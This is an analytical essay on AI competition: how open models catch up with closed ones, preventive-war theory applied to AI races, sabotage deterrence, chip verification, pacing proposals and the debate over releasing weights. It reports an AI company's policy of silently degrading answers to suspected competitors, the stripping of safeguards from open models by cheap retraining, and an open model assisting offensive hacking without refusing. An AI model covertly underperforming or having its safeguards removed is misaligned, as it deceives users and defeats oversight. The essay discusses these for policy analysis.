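Publication gives followers the easiest way to copy a leader. In 2017 Google researchers published a paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Published weights help even more, because a follower can continue training a finished model instead of starting from nothing. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

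A follower can also learn from a closed model without seeing its weights, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. Small models learn less this way. R1 scored 80 percent on a difficult mathematics contest, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Distilled models may also do worse on work that their makers didn't test.

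Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral in France, but higher pay is a reason to stay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences.

Rivals can steal what the leader refuses to publish or sell. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI technology while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stealing a model's weights could be quick, since a model the size of Qwen3.8, at 2.4 terabytes, would take a little over five hours to copy at one gigabit per second. The thief would have a finished model, but not necessarily the methods for building the next one.

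Knowing that something is possible sometimes helps others do it. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. Epoch AI sees similar effects in AI. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason step by step, several laboratories had similar models within months. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made o1 much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance improved as the model did more computing for each answer.

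Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. It guesses that distillation helps as much as having several times more computing power, but not ten times more. A follower that knew exactly what to do might still need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research.

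### A model of catching up

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps (1966) published a simple model of this process in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. The frontier, T, grows at a constant rate g. A follower at level A closes a fraction d of the gap each year:

yearly change in A = d × (T − A)

A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, so it grows quickly. Its growth slows as it approaches the frontier, until it is growing at the same rate as the leader. From then on d × (T − A) equals g × A, and the gap settles at:

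- Ratio of the leader's level to the follower's: (d + g)/d
- Time lag in years: ln((d + g)/d)/g

The lag is the time the frontier takes to grow by that ratio. With d = 1:

| Growth rate, g | Frontier multiplies each year by | Leader's level relative to follower's | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.95 years |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.69 years |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 0.46 years |
| 10 | 22,000 | 11 | 0.24 years |

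Raising g from 1 to 10 cuts the lag from over eight months to under three. But the leader goes from being twice as capable as the follower to 11 times as capable. Kokotajlo's correction rested on the same difference between a lead in ideas and a lead in time.

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's depends only on the frontier's growth rate, g, relative to the speed of copying, d. If g and d both rose to 10, the leader would stay twice as capable and the lag would fall to 25 days. Copying alone never closes the gap completely while the frontier is growing, so a follower has to make discoveries of its own to overtake the leader.

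### Why "only months behind" can mislead

A lag in months is a poor measure of relative strength unless we also know the frontier's growth rate, g. If the follower is four months behind, the leader is 1.4 times as capable when g is 1 and 28 times as capable when g is 10.

Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using METR's data on the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, that length has doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open one can manage roughly 7-hour tasks.

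If the catch-up model applies, those figures imply that d is about 2. Half the gap would then disappear in about four months if closed models stopped improving. If closed models improved twice as fast and copying didn't speed up, the lag would fall to 3.6 months, but closed models would handle tasks 2.5 times as long. Reporting only the lag would therefore make open models appear to be catching up.

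Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If those trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, though they would need more than copying to do so.

### The record of countries

Nelson and Phelps, who studied economic growth, thought the speed of copying depended on education, partly because better-educated farmers adopted new methods sooner. Japan shows how much a well-prepared follower can gain. Its income per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about four fifths in 1990, after decades of licensing foreign technology and improving on it. Japan then stopped catching up and fell back somewhat.

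Most countries did much worse. The World Bank counted 101 middle-income economies in 1960, of which only 13 had become high-income by 2008. Many of the others had access to the same textbooks and machines, but lacked the skills, capital or institutions to use them well.

Countries can be a long way behind in time without being very far behind in income. If income per person grows at 2 percent a year, as is typical of rich countries, a country with half the leader's income per person is about 35 years behind. In AI, by contrast, a lag of a few months could mean a large difference in ability.

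*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) found that over the past two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries in how soon they adopted new technologies shrank, but the gap in how intensively they used them grew. AI could easily repeat this pattern, because downloading a model is much easier than using it widely.

### How far open models are behind

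Most measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones take an open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. Raschka does this with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Epoch AI's latest general estimate averages the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions that are supposed to be private.

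Others measure particular skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests hacking, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

| Measurement | Models or period | Lag |
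|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro on release, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, general ability | The same model on 3 December | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
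| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 29 days further behind in 29 days because no better open model came out. The lag is shortest when measured on the day of a strong release, while Epoch AI's average includes the time between releases.

The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

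The difference between results on public and private benchmarks is more worrying for open models. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, and those with less money may do this more. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the lag on real work is probably even longer than on private benchmarks. But its estimate of the lag on private benchmarks may be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores, and because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the benchmarks.

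The size of the lead also depends on how long and difficult the task is. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did only as well as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

None of these methods counts models that the companies keep to themselves. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Fable 5. Open developers also take time to release their models, so we can't simply add these delays to the lag.

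Even a correct estimate of a model's lag in months can obscure how far its capabilities are behind the frontier. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' main index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had reached 60 by then, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

### How the lag has moved since 2024

Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on its release in December.

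Other estimates differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so its estimate of four months for early 2026 is a slight increase. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025, had since shrunk. Barry's later result suggests that it may not have kept shrinking after the large advances in closed models in April 2026, although Barry and AISI used different tests.

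Cloutier and colleagues report the clearest evidence that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. This took 16 months in the first era (March 2023 to July 2024), 8.5 months in the second, and 4.8 or 6 months in the third, depending on which closed model they use. But they measure when open models reach the starting point of an era, and the frontier has moved on by then. In the catch-up model, faster progress by the leader would also shorten these times, so the shorter times don't show that open models are getting closer in ability. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for daily work after Kimi K3 had beaten it on their tests.

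If frontier progress has sped up as much as METR's report on Anthropic suggests, a constant lag would mean a growing gap in ability. Epoch AI's index doesn't yet show one. The average gap was about 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 in early 2026, and Mozilla puts it at 5 on 1 September. These numbers are probably too close to infer either convergence or divergence, especially since Epoch AI's estimate of 8 could be anywhere from 7 to 11.

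Extrapolating a shrinking lag to zero has already failed once. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, but on the day itself Raschka found the leading open model 93 days behind.

### Why copying could slow down

The simplest way for companies to slow copying is to keep their best models for their own research, so that followers can't train on the outputs or be sure what is possible. Some advantages may be hard to copy even if the models are sold. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from users, which developers with few users lack.

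Automated research would also reduce the number of people who know the secrets. If 200 researchers know a method and each has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking it, the chance of a leak within a year is 87 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and only ten people understand it, the chance falls to 10 percent. The agents would leave detailed records, though, and a spy who broke into the right computer might get all of them at once.

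Open developers can also stop publishing their models' weights. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8, but in November 2026 it kept those of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Earlier that year, it had kept several of its stronger models closed and published less capable ones, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

Companies can reverse their decisions about whether to publish their models. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source the path forward in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed models. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1. If nobody published new models, actors who can't train their own would fall another month behind every month.

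Slower copying and faster discovery could easily happen together, since automated research might cause both. If g doubled from 1 to 2 and d halved from 1 to 0.5, the leader would go from twice to five times as capable. But the lag would rise only from 8.3 to 9.7 months, so someone watching only the lag might miss most of the change.

### Why it could continue

An AI company that relies on sales must give up revenue to keep a model secret, because every customer sees what the model can do and some will train on its answers. Secrecy may not preserve its lead for long either. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to its Glasswing partners. The company said it was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*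 that an open model had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic had begun selling the related Fable 5 in June, so this doesn't show how long the lead would have lasted under complete secrecy.

AI can speed up copying as well as discovery. A follower's research agents can read every new paper, try to reconstruct a rival's method from hints, and run experiments to check it. In the catch-up model this raises d, and if d rises as fast as g, the leader gains nothing in relative ability. Whether d keeps up with g depends partly on how many experiments the follower can run.

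Production is also spread across the world, which is Davidson's main reason to expect continued diffusion. If the leader's companies use their systems in foreign factories, local engineers could take the resulting robots apart and learn from them.

Suppliers can also help keep a race open. A company such as ASML, whose knowledge would save the leader months of work, could refuse a bad offer and wait to deal with a follower six months behind. This works only if the follower can still catch up and the leader can't replace the supplier first.

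Foreign producers would gain more if AI companies competed with one another. If several sold similar systems, a German factory could bargain for a low price and keep most of the profit. A single seller could charge monopoly prices and use the money to buy the factories. It could also instruct its systems not to help anyone copy the products, a restriction that would be much harder to enforce if a rival offered the same help without it.

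## Striking or bargaining before the balance shifts

A follower that doubts it can copy a leader fast enough may launch a preventive attack, which is an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree peacefully on roughly the division that a war would produce. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states may still attack because the rising side can't credibly promise to keep such an agreement once it has grown stronger.

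### A promise nobody can believe

Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 units a year. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 percent chance from next year on. A war permanently destroys 20 percent of the benefits, and the winner takes the rest. By attacking now, the declining state can expect 48 units a year (60 percent of 80). If it waits, the rising state can expect 56 units a year from a war (70 percent of 80) and won't settle for less, which leaves at most 44 for the declining state. The rising state would promise the declining state 50 today, but next year it could demand more, and the declining state would have to give in. Both know this, so the declining state attacks, although a lasting 50–50 split would have been better for both.

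Powell (2006) worked out a general condition for this kind of failure. The bargaining surplus is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could get by fighting. If power shifts by more than the surplus from one period to the next, no deal can hold. For states that care almost as much about later years as about this one, war follows if:

Δ × (1 − c) > c

Here Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning, and c is the share of the benefits that war destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If the rising state's chance rose only to 60 percent, the left side would be 0.16 and peace would be possible.

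| Share that war destroys | Shift in power above which attacking pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

If a war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. The rising state in the example could try to prevent war by handing over all 100 units this year. If both states value each year's benefits 5 percent less than the previous year's, the declining state would value that offer the same as 46.8 units every year, which is less than the 48 it expects from war. If the same 30-point rise took three years in equal steps, the rising state could hand over all 100 units in each of those years, and the offer would be worth 52 units a year, more than war. A shift that takes a few months leaves much less time for such transfers.

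Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. The United States didn't expect Iraq to invade it after taking Kuwait in 1990, but an Iraq that controlled much more of the Gulf's oil would have had leverage over the American economy. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. This fear made them more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

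### Other reasons to attack early

An advantage to striking first can prevent a deal even if neither side is growing stronger. Suppose two equal states each have a 65 percent chance of winning if they attack first and a 35 percent chance if the other does, and war again destroys 20 percent of the benefits. Each can expect 52 percent of the original benefits by attacking first, so no division satisfies both. If attacking first gave only a 60 percent chance of winning, each would need 48 percent and a deal would be possible. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war alone, because the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. More often, such advantages probably reduce the range of deals that both sides would accept.

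A government may also refuse a deal that would be good for its country. In Powell's model, a ruling faction keeps most of the country's gains while it stays in office. Suppose it keeps 80 percent in office and 20 percent out of it, and winning a war would raise its chance of staying in office from 50 to 90 percent. If its country has a 60 percent chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of what's at stake, the faction needs a 71 percent share to prefer peace, but the other country will concede at most 68 percent. A leader who had staked their career on winning an AI race might make the same calculation.

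Deterring a rival forever can also cost more than fighting it. A state that spends 20 percent of its income on deterrence keeps 80 percent. If it has a 90 percent chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of its income and removes the threat for good, it can expect to keep 81 percent by fighting. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship.

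### Several powers at once

When there are more than two powers, those that feel threatened can attack together. Niou and Ordeshook's *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (1987) adds a second period to their model of balancing. States may attack in the first period, alone or in coalitions, to prevent what would happen in the second, but some threatened systems have a peaceful solution.

Suppose any majority wins and, to use illustrative numbers, A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 units. Only A's holdings are about to double. A would then have 80 of 140 units and could defeat the other two together. B and C hold 60 of the 100 units now, so they can destroy A first. A can remove their reason to do so by giving them about 7 units immediately. Its remaining 33 or so would double to about 67, which equals what B and C would hold between them and is still more than A has today. If A's holdings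 were about to grow tenfold, it would have to give away about 31 of its 40 units and hope that the others didn't destroy it before it grew.

Fearon notes that European states once expected any state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains. A leader in AI could similarly compensate its rivals with chips or access to its models. Powell's work suggests caution about concessions that shift military power all at once, as giving up a strategic mountain pass can. Chips can be handed over in small instalments, but a set of model weights can't usefully be divided that way.

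### Deterrence by sabotage

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it, mainly because promises would not be credible. The other cause it takes from Fearon is private information. In 1904 Japan knew its army was better than Russia's leaders thought, but it couldn't prove this without revealing how it planned to win. A government with a powerful secret model would have a similar problem, since a demonstration might help rivals copy the model or prepare for it.

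Whether a rival gains by attacking depends heavily on the means of attack. Suppose an AI project would raise a state's chance of winning a conflict from 40 percent to certainty. By Powell's condition, a rival gains by attacking if the attack destroys less than 37.5 percent of what is at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more. Sabotage through computer networks might destroy only 5 percent, in which case the rival would gain even if the project had just a one in ten chance of success. But the formula assumes that an attack settles the conflict permanently, and sabotage may only delay the project.

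In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this temptation, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that appeared to be seeking sole control of superintelligence would face spying, then hidden cyberattacks on its training runs, then open attacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally missile strikes on its data centres. Expecting this, no state would try. They think the major powers are already more or less in this position, and want governments to make it safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

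Such deterrence works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), a paper discussed in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to arm. If others can observe that decision, the threat of attack is enough to prevent it. If they can't, some states will try to arm in secret, and others may attack a state that isn't arming. Debs and Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

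AI is closer to the hidden case, because a rival's training methods and unreleased models are hard to judge from outside. Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of AI's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. This makes an early attack less likely, but also makes the threat of one less convincing.

It's also unclear whether sabotage would work. A cyberattack might ruin a training run, but a developer with backups could start again and would be harder to surprise the second time. Missiles would do more lasting damage, but both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette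 and Demelash (2025) also consider preventive attack unlikely. Patell and Guest place that paper at the low end of the range of opinion and *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end.

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the danger. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also escalate more easily during an AI race. Sabotage therefore looks more credible and more tempting as the time left to negotiate runs out.

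### Dozens of projects and public weights

The strategy was designed for a few great powers, and it works badly with more actors. If saboteurs have a 90 percent chance of finding and stopping any one dangerous project, they have an 81 percent chance of stopping both of two projects and a 4 percent chance of stopping all of thirty. Each state can also hope that another will take the risk of attacking.

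Mistaken attacks become more common too. Suppose each of thirty projects has an independent 3 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a particular harmless rival is about to break away, and attacking it. That rival then has a 59 percent chance of being attacked by at least one of the other 29 within a year. It may not know which of them attacked, so it may retaliate against the wrong one, and a threat of retaliation that could fall on any project does little to deter a particular one.

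Published weights limit what sabotage can achieve. A developer whose models are deleted can fall back on the best model it can download, which by Raschka's measure was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. Destroying its chips and power supply could set it back much further. Published weights therefore give an attacker who wants a lasting effect a reason to skip quiet cyberattacks and bomb the developer's facilities instead. Sabotage is nearly useless against people who only run published models, because copies are everywhere and most of the machines are too small to find.

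### Verifiable limits on hardware

Checks on computing hardware could give rivals some assurance without an attack. Aarne and Petrie propose a chip mechanism that could either prove compliance or enforce it. A state can stop providing proof at any time, but the others will notice and can respond. Proof is also easier to accept than enforcement. But enforcement applies even to smuggled chips, so it works better against states that quietly let some of their chips "go missing".

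Neither would cover every chip. Governments would have to deal with existing chips that lack the mechanism, and Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt the graphics chips in home computers. They expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to remain available, which would matter little for training the most powerful models but more for running models that have already leaked. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, which may be too slow if AI starts to speed up its own progress in 2027.

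What the hardware should guarantee is a harder political question. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting too far ahead. Aarne and Petrie list several forms:

- caps on the computing power that goes into a model, or on each country's total
- caps on what models can do, which would require tests that nobody could cheat
- a duty to share access to the best models
- vetoes, which would let each bloc switch off much of the others' AI hardware
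- a single international project for all frontier development

They compare the vetoes to a less explosive version of deterrence by sabotage, and expect states to use them mostly as leverage to make a leader slow down or share. Caps on inputs are easier to check than caps on ability, but training methods would keep improving under them, and a country with more chips could run more AI researchers to improve those methods.

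A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead as long as it doesn't threaten anybody's survival. The leader might promise not to build anything that could defeat another state's nuclear forces. The 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences was a narrow promise of this kind, and the United States left it in 2002. Verifying a promise that covered weapons nobody has invented yet would require monitoring a country's entire research system.

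According to Aarne and Petrie, leaders would much rather give a sovereignty guarantee than agree to balance, because a guarantee lets them keep most of the value of their lead. Followers have reason to hold out for balance early, because a follower that accepts a guarantee may be too far behind to bargain over unforeseen weapons by the time they appear.

### How a leader could show restraint

Patell and Guest argue that a leader can't do much to reassure its rivals by paying to show good intentions. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 units to the United States whatever its plans, and domination would be worth another 100 if it were aggressive. A peaceful United States would pay up to 20 units to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive one would pay up to 120 for the chance to wait and strike later. Rivals therefore couldn't tell from the payment whether the United States was peaceful.

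Penalties that fall only on a leader that breaks its word are better evidence. A public promise puts a country's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country would care less what others thought. Patell and Guest think putting chips at risk is more promising. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over a network. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To prevent that, the United States might have to attack the host and the victim at once, which would be harder than attacking the victim alone.

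They also suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, and designing weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Some of these steps could backfire if rivals take them as a sign that the United States expects to have such weapons soon. Government promises alone may not be enough, because rivals don't always distinguish companies from the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American national power.

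American restraint can prevent a war even if rivals aren't fully convinced of it, because they may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would last. If they expect to catch up within five years, they need to believe in American restraint only for those five years.

### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

In Powell's model, a slower shift leaves more time for bargaining and compensation, which is one reason to slow AI down. Dario Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

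He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Its rivals haven't stopped, so a delay by one company mostly changes which company is ahead.

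On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The proposed measure is perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Kaplan replied for Anthropic that perplexity is easy to game and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure. If developers could get around a limit without detection, the problem of hidden projects would return.

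### Who would stay in front

These plans could narrow the present gaps or preserve them, depending on their details. Suppose a leader reaches some level of ability in January and its follower reaches it in April. If every developer has to wait three months at that level, the leader moves on in April and the follower in July, so the lead is still three months. If only the leader has to wait, the lead disappears. A rule that nobody may pass that level until June would also let the follower catch up.

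| Measure | Effect on the gap between leader and followers | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| The same cap on computing power for every country | Narrows it | Nobody directly |
| Caps in proportion to present computing power | Freezes it | Any country that starts with little |
| Vetoes over others' hardware | Lets followers hold the leader back | States without a veto |
| A sovereignty guarantee | Allows it to grow | Followers, from leadership but not from survival |
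| The same waiting period for every developer | Preserves the lead in time | Developers that can't afford to wait |
| A shared limit on ability | Narrows it while the limit holds | Developers that can't afford to prove safety |

Equal caps and shared limits would do the most to stabilize a world of several powers, but they are also the terms a leader has the most reason to refuse. A leader could more easily accept a sovereignty guarantee, which might prevent a war. The guarantee would protect the followers' existence, but their influence would still shrink.

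Among companies, fixed costs weigh most heavily on the smallest. Suppose testing, evaluators and waiting cost every developer $500 million a year. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so it would spend less than 1 percent of its revenue on them, while a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend half. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is fair to the extent that the rules reach companies that pose little danger. Rules that apply only to the strongest models would burden the leaders most at first, but a newcomer that got close enough to compete with them would have to meet the same costs with much less money.

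## What releasing model weights does to the balance

Testing rules and waiting periods can bind a developer that keeps its models on its own machines. They do little to restrain people who have already downloaded a model, so a developer that publishes weights gives up its own control over the model and most of its government's. People who want power to stay divided disagree about whether publishing weights helps.

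### The case for release

One argument for openness is that a few companies shouldn't decide who may work on advanced AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), the software entrepreneur Andy Konwinski cited an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some answers when users appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company's mistake was assuming it had the right to make that decision. He also thinks wide participation makes AI safer, because more researchers can find mistakes: "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." He wants a research commons with public and private money and enough computing power to work at the frontier, not openness regardless of the consequences.

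Mark Zuckerberg went further in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business. He thinks no single system could serve everyone, because people want different things: "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence." He thinks the most dangerous scenario is a laboratory training powerful models and keeping them for itself, because nobody else's systems could check them.

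Other supporters of a multipolar world add that having several independent systems makes it more likely that at least one does what people want. Humans too weak to defeat a superintelligent system might still decide a conflict between two such systems by helping the better one.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a reason in *d/acc* (2025) to be selective about releasing weights. He thinks decentralised and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects a period of general conflict and then "rule by the strongest". He therefore wants to speed up technologies that favour defence without handing more power to a central authority. By that standard, publishing a model that repairs software would help and publishing one that designs pathogens would do harm, though a general model may do both. He later proposed forcing companies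 to share technology, according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*.

Much of Zuckerberg's essay is about access to Meta's own products. Jeremy Daly, a critic of the essay, calls such access "a terminal to the king's computer". Publishing weights is different because Meta can't withdraw a model that somebody has downloaded, whereas it can withdraw an agent that runs on its servers.

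### The case against

Releasing a model's weights gives attackers the same model as everyone else. The news site The Decoder reported that when the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, it helped with offensive hacking without refusing, although the best American models were much better at hacking. If a model does refuse, people can retrain it to comply. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that someone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing power. They also described break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

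Zuckerberg argues that the police and the military will have more computing power than criminals, and so will get more out of the same models. That may be true, though the same advantage would also help a government against its own citizens. His argument relies on unequal computing power to protect people from criminals, but protecting them from the state would require computing power to be more evenly spread.

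Release is also irreversible, because a developer that withholds a model can still publish it later but can't recall it after that. If ten developers had equivalent models and each had an independent 10 percent chance of publishing, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one did, so the least cautious developer tends to decide for everyone. But withholding a model can have irreversible results too. If a laboratory used a private model to gain a decisive strategic advantage, publishing the model afterwards wouldn't restore the balance.

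The objection that matters most for the balance of power is that release leaves hardware where it is. Suppose an actor's strength is its number of chips multiplied by the work each chip does, and the leader's private model does twice as much work per chip as anything its rivals can build. A published model would let the rivals catch up in work per chip. The leader's share of total strength would then be:

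| Leader's share of all chips | No published model | Published model 80% as good as the leader's | Published model equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 45% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| 75% | 86% | 79% | 75% |

A leader with 40 percent of the chips loses its majority once its rivals can download a good enough model, but a leader with more than half keeps its majority however good the published model is. The United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power in Segal's figures, while no single company appears to have close to half. Releasing weights may therefore balance power among companies more than among countries.

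The gap between countries may also last. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in April 2026 that China still couldn't make frontier AI chips at the scale its ambitions required. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded research commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest laboratories. He hopes that a smaller budget will push its researchers towards methods the laboratories overlook.

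The newsletter Platformer objects to treating safety as a question of who holds power, because people might lose control of AI systems however widely they share them. Zuckerberg acknowledges a version of this danger, writing that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. With 2 percent of the world's computing power, it would outweigh the other 98 percent about two to one. He argues that companies must build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. This approach depends on the restraint of a few very large companies, and published weights play little part in it.

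### How release changes each force

| Force | Likely effect of release | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Helps weaker actors resist a leader | Whether they have enough hardware between them |
| Decisiveness | Could lower or raise it | Whether holders keep offline copies and run different models |
| Attack and defence | Helps attackers first, perhaps defenders later | How fast defenders repair what they find |
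| Economies of scale | Leaves the advantage of size in place | How much of the work can run in parallel |
| Compounding leads | Slows them | Whether published models are good enough for AI research |
| Copying | Speeds it up | Whether developers keep publishing |
| Preventive attack | Reduces followers' fear but may hurry a leader | Whether power shifts gradually or suddenly |

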